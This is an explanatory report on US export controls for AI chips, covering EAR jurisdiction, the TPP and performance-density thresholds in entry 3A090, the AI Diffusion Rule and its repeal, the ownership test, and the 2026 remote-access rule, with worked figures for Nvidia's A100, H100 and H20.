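# Calibrated Export Controls on AI Chips and the Measures Proposed to Verify Them

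## How US law controls the sale of an AI chip abroad

Artificial intelligence (AI) chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, are processors specialized for the arithmetic used to train and run advanced AI. The United States government uses export controls to decide which buyers abroad may have them. These controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a body of rules on trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the EAR. BIS usually writes the rules too, but it attributed its most recent chip rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

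The first controls on AI chips date from October 2022 and applied to China. BIS has revised them repeatedly since then, mostly to close routes by which Chinese companies still obtained computing power, and sometimes to loosen a restriction. The purpose has stayed much the same. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency gives as its concern AI models that could help a foreign state develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. (That rule uses the words "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI", following an executive order.)

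### Why governments control chips

A government that wants to limit who can build advanced AI has few things it can withhold. Researchers publish their algorithms, and anyone with access to a dataset or a finished model can copy it. Chips, however, are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and install. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or models. It is detectable, because a training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip. It is also quantifiable, because the number of operations in a training run is a rough proxy for what the resulting model can do.

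Quantity matters because training a large model within a few months takes thousands of chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, running at perhaps 40 percent of that rate in practice, completes about 3 × 10^21 operations in ninety days. Finishing a run of 10^25 operations in that time therefore takes some 3,200 such chips. A buyer can hide a few dozen chips in luggage but would find it harder to acquire several thousand unnoticed. Ansari also reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so demand for chips has grown even as each chip has become faster.

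Few companies can meet that demand. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading chips, including those designed by the US company Nvidia, and depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A few governments can therefore restrict the supply if they cooperate.

Ansari lists several weak points in this case for controlling chips. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same hardware. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, which makes it harder to detect. Chipmaking may also not stay concentrated, and Ansari expects hardware controls to be practical only for a limited time. Chip controls restrict how much computing power a rival has, which only imperfectly limits what its models can do.

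### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The EAR can apply to a chip for as long as the chip is in use, well beyond its first sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three events that can require permission:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The term also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which matters more for chip designs than for finished chips.
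- A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change in the end user or the end use of an item within one foreign country.

A chip shipped through other countries counts as an export to its destination. For example, a chip that passes through Singapore on its way to Vietnam counts as an export to Vietnam.

An in-country transfer can happen without anyone moving the chip. For example, a data center in Osaka could sell its accelerators to a neighboring company, which changes the end user, or start using them for a different purpose, which changes the end use. Either change can require a license years after the original purchase, and the party that needs the license may never have dealt with the US seller.

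Renting out computing power fits these definitions badly, because the chip stays where it is and the customer only sends work to it over a network. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. In November 2026 BIS narrowed its position by treating the supply of large amounts of computing to Chinese companies as an end use of the chips, which brings such remote access under the rules for exports, reexports and transfers.

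### One sale, step by step

Suppose a US company has designed an accelerator, and a data center operator in Japan orders several thousand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* has 29 steps, most of which serve to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The seller must also consider what else the parties do, since it may be barred from any transaction with someone who finances or ships goods for a weapons project.

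The seller first classifies the chip by comparing it with the entries on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalog of controlled goods. AI chips that meet certain performance thresholds fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and needs a license far less often. The seller may classify the item itself or request a ruling from BIS, which must provide one. A seller who gets the classification wrong still needs any license that the correct one would have required.

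The seller next checks the destination. For most goods, this means looking up the country in a table called the Country Chart, where an X means that a license is required. For AI chips, a separate part of the EAR lists the destinations that require a license. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are now the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China), two other country groups, and Malaysia and four other countries that BIS considers diversion risks. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its authorization does not allow. Japan is on none of these lists, so the destination alone does not make a license necessary.

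The sale might still need a license because of the end user. If the Japanese operator is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the seller needs a license even though the chips are going to Japan, because the EAR also considers where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS dates this requirement to November 2023 and affirmed in 2026 that it was still enforcing it. The seller also has to check the buyer against lists of named parties, mainly the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other persons subject to special license requirements.

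Now suppose that the operator is wholly Japanese but plans to rent most of its capacity to an AI developer in Beijing. The chip, destination and buyer don't trigger a license requirement, but the sale may still need a license because of the end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to read all the end-user and end-use prohibitions before deciding which apply to the planned transaction. Several of these prohibitions depend on whether the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, so whether the sale needs a license can depend on what the seller asked the customer and how carefully it checked the answers.

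If no prohibition applies, the seller may ship without a license, though it must still keep records and, for exports from the United States, file a declaration. If one does apply, the seller looks for a license exception, a standing permission for a defined kind of transaction. Exceptions seldom help when the license requirement arises from a forbidden user or use rather than from the item and its destination. Few have been available for AI chips from the start. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a law firm's summary of the 2022 rule, lists three for entry 3A090, which cover replacement parts, government use, and certain technology and software.

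If no license exception applies, the seller applies to BIS for a license. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy for that kind of transaction. If the policy is a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows exceptional reasons. Under case-by-case review, BIS judges the application on its merits against stated conditions. An approved license can also carry conditions, and breaking them is itself a violation.

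The seller answers nearly all of these questions before BIS sees anything. A company that wrongly concludes it needs no license, or that accepts a false answer from its customer, may never submit the sale to the agency for review.

### Chips made in Taiwan

The accelerator in this example would probably never enter the United States. A US company designs it, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a carrier takes it from there to Japan. The obvious legal bases for US jurisdiction over such a shipment are doubtful. The EAR covers goods of US origin wherever they are, but this chip is made in Taiwan. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US parts make up more than a minimum share of their value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations, but a bare chip may contain no US parts.

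The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain foreign goods because of the technology used to make them, regardless of what they contain. The *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out two conditions for the advanced computing version of the rule.

One condition is that the product must fall under 3A090, 4A090 or a closely related entry and be connected to US technology in one of two ways. It must either be the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or come from a plant that is, or has a "major component" that is, the direct product of specified US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine made directly from the specified US technology or software is therefore enough to bring a factory's AI chips under the rule.

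The other condition concerns destination, and for AI chips any destination in the world meets it. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026, when it repealed most of the regulation that had introduced it.

Although the rule does not mention Taiwan, it applies there because advanced chip factories use US equipment and software. It also applies regardless of the designer's nationality. If a Chinese company designs an accelerator above the thresholds and a Taiwanese factory makes it with US tools, the factory needs a license to ship it to China.

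A chip that meets both conditions is subject to the EAR, so its shipment from Taiwan to Japan is a reexport. That does not by itself mean the shipment needs a license. The seller determines this by following the same steps as for a chip shipped from California.

The rule does not cover a chip that a factory makes without the specified US technology, and BIS restricts exports of chipmaking equipment partly to keep China from building up its own advanced production. Legal jurisdiction over a chip also does not guarantee physical access to it. BIS may carry out checks abroad before it grants a license and after the goods arrive, but the EAR requires BIS officials to act within the host country's laws as far as possible. In practice, an inspection in Taiwan or Malaysia depends on local cooperation.

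### What "calibrated" and "verifiable" mean

A control is calibrated when the restriction varies with the chip, the buyer, the quantity or the safeguards that the buyer accepts. A ban on all chip sales to a country is not calibrated. The November 2026 rule is calibrated in all four respects. It covers only certain categories of chip. It distinguishes buyers by the location of their headquarters. Its restriction on data centers that serve Chinese companies applies only above 12 million units of total processing performance, the EAR's measure of computing rate. In the five countries that BIS considers diversion risks, it exempts US-owned buyers if the seller files reports.

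Calibrated controls can keep chips from a military rival without cutting off an allied hospital or university. But calibration makes the rules more complex, and every distinction gives buyers a threshold to stay just below or a reason to misrepresent who they are.

A control is verifiable if someone can find out whether the parties kept its terms. Some terms are harder to check than others. An engineer can measure a chip's performance from a single sample, but an investigator may need company records from several countries to establish who ultimately owns a buyer. A data center operator's logs show how much computing it sells to a particular customer, but outsiders do not normally see them. Location is hard to verify because a chip can be moved after delivery, so an answer that was correct that day can be wrong a month later.

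Ansari argues that export controls depend on abilities they do not provide: confirming end use after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping forbidden parties from renting equivalent computing elsewhere. This slightly overstates the gaps in the law, which provides for inspections after shipment and has restricted rentals directly since November 2026. It is closer to the truth in practice, since an inspector who finds the chips in place on one visit learns little about the rest of the year. Tamper-proof hardware is probably out of reach, so for verification Ansari proposes only that tampering should leave evidence, as in the inspection of nuclear facilities.

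### Outline of the rules, October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) creates the first controls on advanced AI chips.
- October 2023: BIS widens the controls, the subject of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment.
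- 15 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with license requirements for the whole world.
- 16 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out customer checks for chip factories and packaging companies.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
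- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own by half or more (the Affiliates Rule), then suspends the change in November.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves certain chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 9 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027.
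- 19 November 2026: The rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2026: Congress considers further chip controls in the annual defense bill.

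## How the rules measure a chip

A seller first classifies an AI chip, mostly by arithmetic. Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List uses two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much computing a chip can do, and performance density measures how much it can do per square millimeter of silicon.

### Total processing performance

Training or running a model consists largely of one operation, repeated trillions of times: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security builds its measure on this multiply-accumulate operation:

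TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The rate on a data sheet normally includes this doubling, so a seller can multiply that rate by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

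Bit length is in the formula because AI chips can trade precision for speed. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so speed multiplied by bit length stays about the same. If a chip's number formats give different values, the seller must use the highest. The seller must also use the highest rate the manufacturer claims and add up the performance of all the processing units on the chip. The seller does not count the doubled rates that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip some zeros.

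The first version of the measure, in October 2022, multiplied bit length by "operations" without defining an operation. Exporters complained that the industry had no consistent definition either. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and in October 2023 it adopted the current formula after working with its technical advisory committee.

Nvidia rates its A100, released in 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,830. Both exceed 4,800, the main cut-off since 2022, but the A100 exceeds it by only 4 percent.

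### The 2022 test and the chips Nvidia designed around it

According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the original control applied to a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

The rationale for the second condition was that a fast chip with slow links should be worth less for training than its TPP suggests. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another. If the links are slow, the chips spend part of their time waiting.

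A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the control by missing either one. Nvidia kept the computing power and slowed the links. In China it sold the A800 in place of the A100, with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, and later the H800 in place of the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the chips inside these products basically identical to the controlled versions, although the H800 also had weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

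Good engineers could work around the slower links. Del Sozzo and colleagues recount that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and changed how it divided the work among them to make up for the lost bandwidth.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned of uncontrolled chips that offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the link-speed condition from 3A090, although it told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping the condition. Without that condition, TPP alone was enough to subject the A800 and H800 to the control.

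Under a control based only on TPP, a designer could have split a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and the customer could have bought more of them. BIS gave this workaround as its reason for adding performance density.

### Performance density and the current cut-offs

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters. Only silicon made with non-planar transistors counts, so a designer cannot lower the figure by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors to the package.

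Suppose Nvidia cut an A100 in half. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but it would also have half the area, so its density would still be about 6. To lower the density, a designer has to spread the same computing over more silicon, which makes each unit of computing more expensive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the cut-offs as follows in February 2025, with the same values as in October 2023:

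| Clause | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Later amendments appear not to have changed these numbers. An April 2026 amendment, also from the Bureau of Industry and Security, changed dates in a note to the entry, and Morrison Foerster's overview of the November 2026 rule lists no new cut-offs.

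Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips. Paragraph .b covers weaker chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security judges a buyer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. In 2023 the agency let sellers ship .b chips to China under a license exception if they notified the agency first and it did not object within 25 days. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers fall outside both paragraphs unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

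The entry covers chips regardless of their technology, including graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors, programmable logic and custom circuits. A general-purpose computer falls under 4A090 if it contains even one controlled chip. One commenter asked for an exemption for civilian products with a single such chip, but BIS refused because buyers could use the exemption to get around the control.

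The table below applies the cut-offs to the A100, the H100 and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 change. The densities are calculated from die areas of 826 square millimeters for the A100 and 814 for the H100 and H20, which share a die design.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | a.1, a.2 |
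| H100 | 989 | 15,830 | 19.4 | a.1, a.2 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | none |

The H20 falls outside clause b.1 because its TPP is below 2,400, and outside b.2 because its density is below 3.2. Its density is low because it is in effect a full-sized H100 die with about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. At the same TPP, a die of 740 square millimeters or less would have brought the H20 under b.2.

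The H20's TPP of 2,368 is probably close to the most Nvidia could have offered. A data center chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more avoids control only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters of logic silicon. Chipmaking machines cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimeters. In practice, a single-die chip must therefore stay below 2,400 to avoid control, and the H20 is within 2 percent of that limit.

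In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain a license for the H20, even though the chip fell outside every clause. The government's grounds included the chip's memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP is a theoretical peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that makers calculate it at a clock speed the chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. How close a chip comes to its peak in practice depends on things outside the formula, mainly memory, links and software.

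Buyers prefer Nvidia in large part because of its software. By 2025 AMD's best chip was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic, but Del Sozzo and colleagues do not consider this enough to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is more efficient than AMD's equivalent and works with more third-party tools. Two chips with equal TPP can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to a developer.

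Link speed has not affected a chip's classification since 2023, and the H20 has links as fast as the H100's.

Memory matters most when a developer runs a finished model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so a single user can get at most about 48 tokens per second. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's computing power, but its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 57 tokens per second.

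This example makes the H20 look somewhat better than it usually is. Operators usually serve many users at once and use each reading of the parameters for all of them, so computing power becomes the constraint again as the number of users grows. Processing a long prompt also takes a lot of computing. Still, TPP is a poor measure of how well a chip generates text, and a growing share of AI computing goes into running models.

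The fast memory in these chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed it under control on the grounds that advanced AI models and supercomputing need its capacity and bandwidth. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, uses a separate density measure, bandwidth divided by the area of the memory package. Memory above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter needs a license for China and other embargoed destinations, though some shipments qualify for a license exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that exports of HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, generally seem to be permitted and that exports of newer generations generally are not.

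Paragraph .c does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. It therefore restricts Chinese companies that want to buy memory for accelerators they design themselves, but it does not limit the memory of a finished Nvidia chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to fill that gap in January 2026, when it made case-by-case review of certain sales to China conditional on ceilings for both memory bandwidth and TPP.

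### How fast chips outgrow the cut-offs

The significance of any fixed threshold in 3A090 changes as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data center chips released from the mid-2000s through 2025. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which suggests that memory increasingly limits chips' performance and that TPP is becoming a less complete measure of chips. Release prices doubled about every five years.

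The research group Epoch AI found lower growth, 36 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic. It covered a wider range of devices and tracked a chip's specialized AI circuits separately from its general-purpose ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because they compete for space on the same chip. Their higher figure is probably more useful for export controls, since TPP counts whichever circuits are fastest.

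The study also measured the gap the rules create between the TPP of the best chip available in the United States and that of the best chip Nvidia could export to restricted countries. Under the cut-offs in force in 2025, these chips were the B300 and the H20, respectively, and the gap was 23.6-fold. The gap fell to 3.54-fold once the United States agreed to let approved customers in China buy the H200, which has the same computing rate as the H100 and more memory. The 2022 rule would have left the same gap, because it allowed the equally fast H800.

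These ratios compare the theoretical peaks of single chips, and they depend on the number format. The figure of 23.6 implies a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, which it reaches with 4-bit numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic its TPP is roughly 36,000, closer to 15 times that of the H20. Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Per dollar, the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200.

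### Fixed thresholds, moving thresholds and limits on quantity

BIS has kept its main cut-off at 4,800 since 2022. The H100 scored about 3.3 times the cut-off, and the B300 scores almost 12 times. Whether BIS should keep the same number depends on what the controls are for.

The case for a fixed threshold is that danger depends on absolute capability. If a given amount of computing lets a military design better missiles, it will still do so after the United States has ten times as much. A fixed threshold also widens the gap every year without anyone revising the rule. This fits the policy Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, announced in 2022. He rejected the earlier "sliding scale" approach of staying a couple of generations ahead, and called for "as large a lead as possible".

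Ordinary products eventually reach any fixed performance threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in October 2022, already had a TPP of about 5,300. The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated some of this and exempted weaker chips not meant for data centers, so that the control would not catch more and more of them over time. One commenter doubted that the United States could keep a large lead if it acted alone, alienated its allies and stopped its companies from selling consumer technology worldwide. Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less effective, because they let chips below it do more.

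A threshold that moves with the frontier would avoid most of these problems. The government could allow exports of any chip with up to a quarter of the TPP of the best one on sale. US companies would keep their foreign customers, and those customers would have less reason to develop or buy alternatives. But if performance keeps doubling every 1.43 years, a rival could buy a chip as powerful as today's best in just under three years. That may be acceptable if the aim is to stay ahead, but not if it is to deny a rival a particular capability. Under an automatic formula, what China may buy would also depend on when Nvidia releases new chips.

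The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not rejected either approach outright. It told commenters in 2023 that its parameters "over time may need to be reevaluated", and it has since changed its limits through individual decisions, most visibly for sales to China. One part of the entry also changes on a schedule. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a, but they can clear a chip without HBM if its transistor count is below a threshold. In the version BIS published in February 2025, that threshold rises from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

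A weakness of both fixed and moving thresholds is that they limit the quality of each chip but not the number of chips. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. A training run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,200 chips of roughly the H100's speed for ninety days, or about 21,700 H20s for the same period. Using that many H20s is expensive and wastes electricity, but the thresholds don't prevent it.

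A limit on total quantity addresses this directly, because the models a developer can train depend on all the computing it controls. Two recent rules set such limits. The November 2026 rule limits data centers that serve Chinese companies to 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security caps a chip's shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States, although that cap rises whenever US sales do.

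The drawback of quantity limits is the record-keeping they require. An inspector can determine a chip's TPP from one sample, but checking a total requires an up-to-date count of the chips a buyer already owns or rents, including those held by subsidiaries or bought second-hand. A buyer can also evade the limit by splitting its orders among several companies so that each stays under it.

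## How buyers are sorted by country and parent company

Whether a seller needs a license to export a chip covered by 3A090 depends mostly on where the buyer is and who owns it. Since 2023 the United States has written three sets of rules for sorting buyers. An ownership test, in force since November 2023, sorts buyers by their ultimate parent company. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put every country into one of three tiers, but BIS never enforced it. The rule of November 2026 requires licenses for a limited list of countries and exempts US-owned buyers in five of them. The ownership test and the November 2026 rule both apply now.

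### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2025, a seller needed a license for an AI chip only if it was going to certain countries or to a company with a parent in an embargoed one. The AI Diffusion Rule introduced what the law firm Kelley Drye calls a worldwide licensing requirement in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. It then relaxed the requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, which commentators called tiers:

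- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A license exception let companies with both their premises and their headquarters in these places buy as many chips as they wanted.
- The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries in Group D:5, including China. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them.
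- The middle tier was everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Companies there could buy chips under license, up to a national cap.

The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 49,900 H100s at 15,830 TPP each. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden White House rounded this to 50,000 and offered to double it for governments that aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

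Because the cap was measured in TPP, it allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. A country that bought only B300s, each with a TPP of about 56,000, would have reached the cap at about 14,000 chips.

Fifty thousand H100s is a lot of computing for most countries, so the cap left a middle-tier country room to develop AI. Running at 40 percent of their peak for ninety days, that many chips could complete a training run of about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, fifteen times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The cap did not leave room for a cluster of the largest size, since the US company xAI had already put about 100,000 H100s into a single data center in Memphis in 2024.

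BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the agency would count licensed exports from 1 January 2025 onward toward the cap, but that validated end users (buyers approved in advance) would have separate allowances. Small orders also did not count toward the cap. Under an exception for "low processing performance", a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, unless it was headquartered in a D:5 country or had an ultimate parent there. The administration expected most orders from universities, hospitals and research organizations to fall under this limit.

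### Objections to the caps

US chip and cloud companies opposed the rule from the start. Nvidia argued that it would weaken the US lead by restricting technology that was already widespread, some of it in ordinary gaming computers. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported security standards for data centers abroad but called for removing the numerical caps. He argued that customers in middle-tier countries could no longer count on getting enough US chips and might turn to China.

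Several governments objected to their place in the middle tier. The European Commission said it was concerned about restrictions on some EU members and their companies. Only ten of the 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, a member of both the EU and NATO, was in the middle tier, so a German company moving its own accelerators from Berlin to Warsaw would have been reexporting them to a capped country. Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were also in the middle tier. The basic cap did not depend on a country's population or the size of its economy, so India and Malta had the same cap.

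The administration replied that the caps were generous and would leave US technology available to foreign governments, healthcare providers and other local businesses. BIS added that a three-year plan gave companies predictability while limiting the "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters.

This answers the complaint about current needs better than the one about later years. A government deciding whether to build its AI industry on US chips has to think about the 2030s, but BIS declined to name any allocation beyond the three years. The threat to buy Chinese chips was weak in early 2025, because Chinese manufacturers could not make enough accelerators even for buyers at home. It was stronger as a prediction about later years, because a country that doubts its future supply has a reason to keep a second supplier, even if that supplier's chips are worse.

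### Two years on the books without enforcement

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS said that the rule would have burdened US companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS promised to formally rescind the rule in the Federal Register and replace it.

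Neither appeared for eighteen months. In the meantime, the text of the AI Diffusion Rule remained part of the EAR, and exporters had to work out from a press release which parts still mattered. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The non-enforcement policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the finding probably changed little in practice.

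BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), the repeal removed the national caps, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and a separate control on the parameters of advanced AI models. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one license exception, for chip manufacturing.

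The caps never stopped a sale, so there was no test of the industry's forecast that customers would turn to China or the administration's forecast that the caps would be high enough.

### The ownership test

If a rule based only on destination required a license for sales to China but not to Malaysia, a Chinese company could avoid it by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have therefore needed a license to supply AI chips to any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer is located.

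To apply the test, a seller has to trace the buyer's owners up to the ultimate parent. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a technology company in Shenzhen. The ultimate parent is in China, so the sale needs a license. A Malaysian company that leases its building from a Chinese landlord or has Chinese customers passes the test, because neither fact changes who owns it. A Chinese investor with a minority stake would probably not change the result either, as long as another company is still the ultimate parent.

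The test went into § 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on particular end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the test, the requirement for the most powerful chips (those under 3A090.a), to § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. This made sense at the time, because if every sale abroad needed a license, there was no reason to have a separate paragraph requiring one for Chinese subsidiaries.

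The move caused a problem when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, because that provision now contained the ownership test for the most powerful chips. The test for the weaker chips under 3A090.b had not moved. An exporter who read the text and the announcement literally could have concluded that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license for a weaker chip but not for a stronger one.

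On 31 May 2026, BIS reasoned in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the ownership test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and so had never been among the requirements the agency stopped enforcing. Its non-enforcement policy covered sales worldwide, except of chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country.

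This is a reasonable reading of an announcement about "new" requirements, and it fits the purpose of the controls much better than the alternative. But BIS could have stated it in the original announcement. The Crowell & Moring blog CM Trade Law blames the uncertainty on how BIS rolled back the AI Diffusion Rule. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap. The article also suggests that Chinese companies may have used an 18-month gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. However, the period of doubt lasted only about twelve and a half months, from the announcement to the guidance.

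BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing chips bought during that period until further notice, provided their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define "bona fide". In the same guidance, BIS also referred companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations, so an exporter who had guessed wrong could not assume that the confusion excused past sales.

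### The November 2026 list

The rule of 19 November 2026 went back to sorting buyers by destination, with a shorter list than the AI Diffusion Rule's. It restored the pre-2025 license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, such as Kazakhstan. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS had to restore this list when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule because the worldwide requirement had replaced it.

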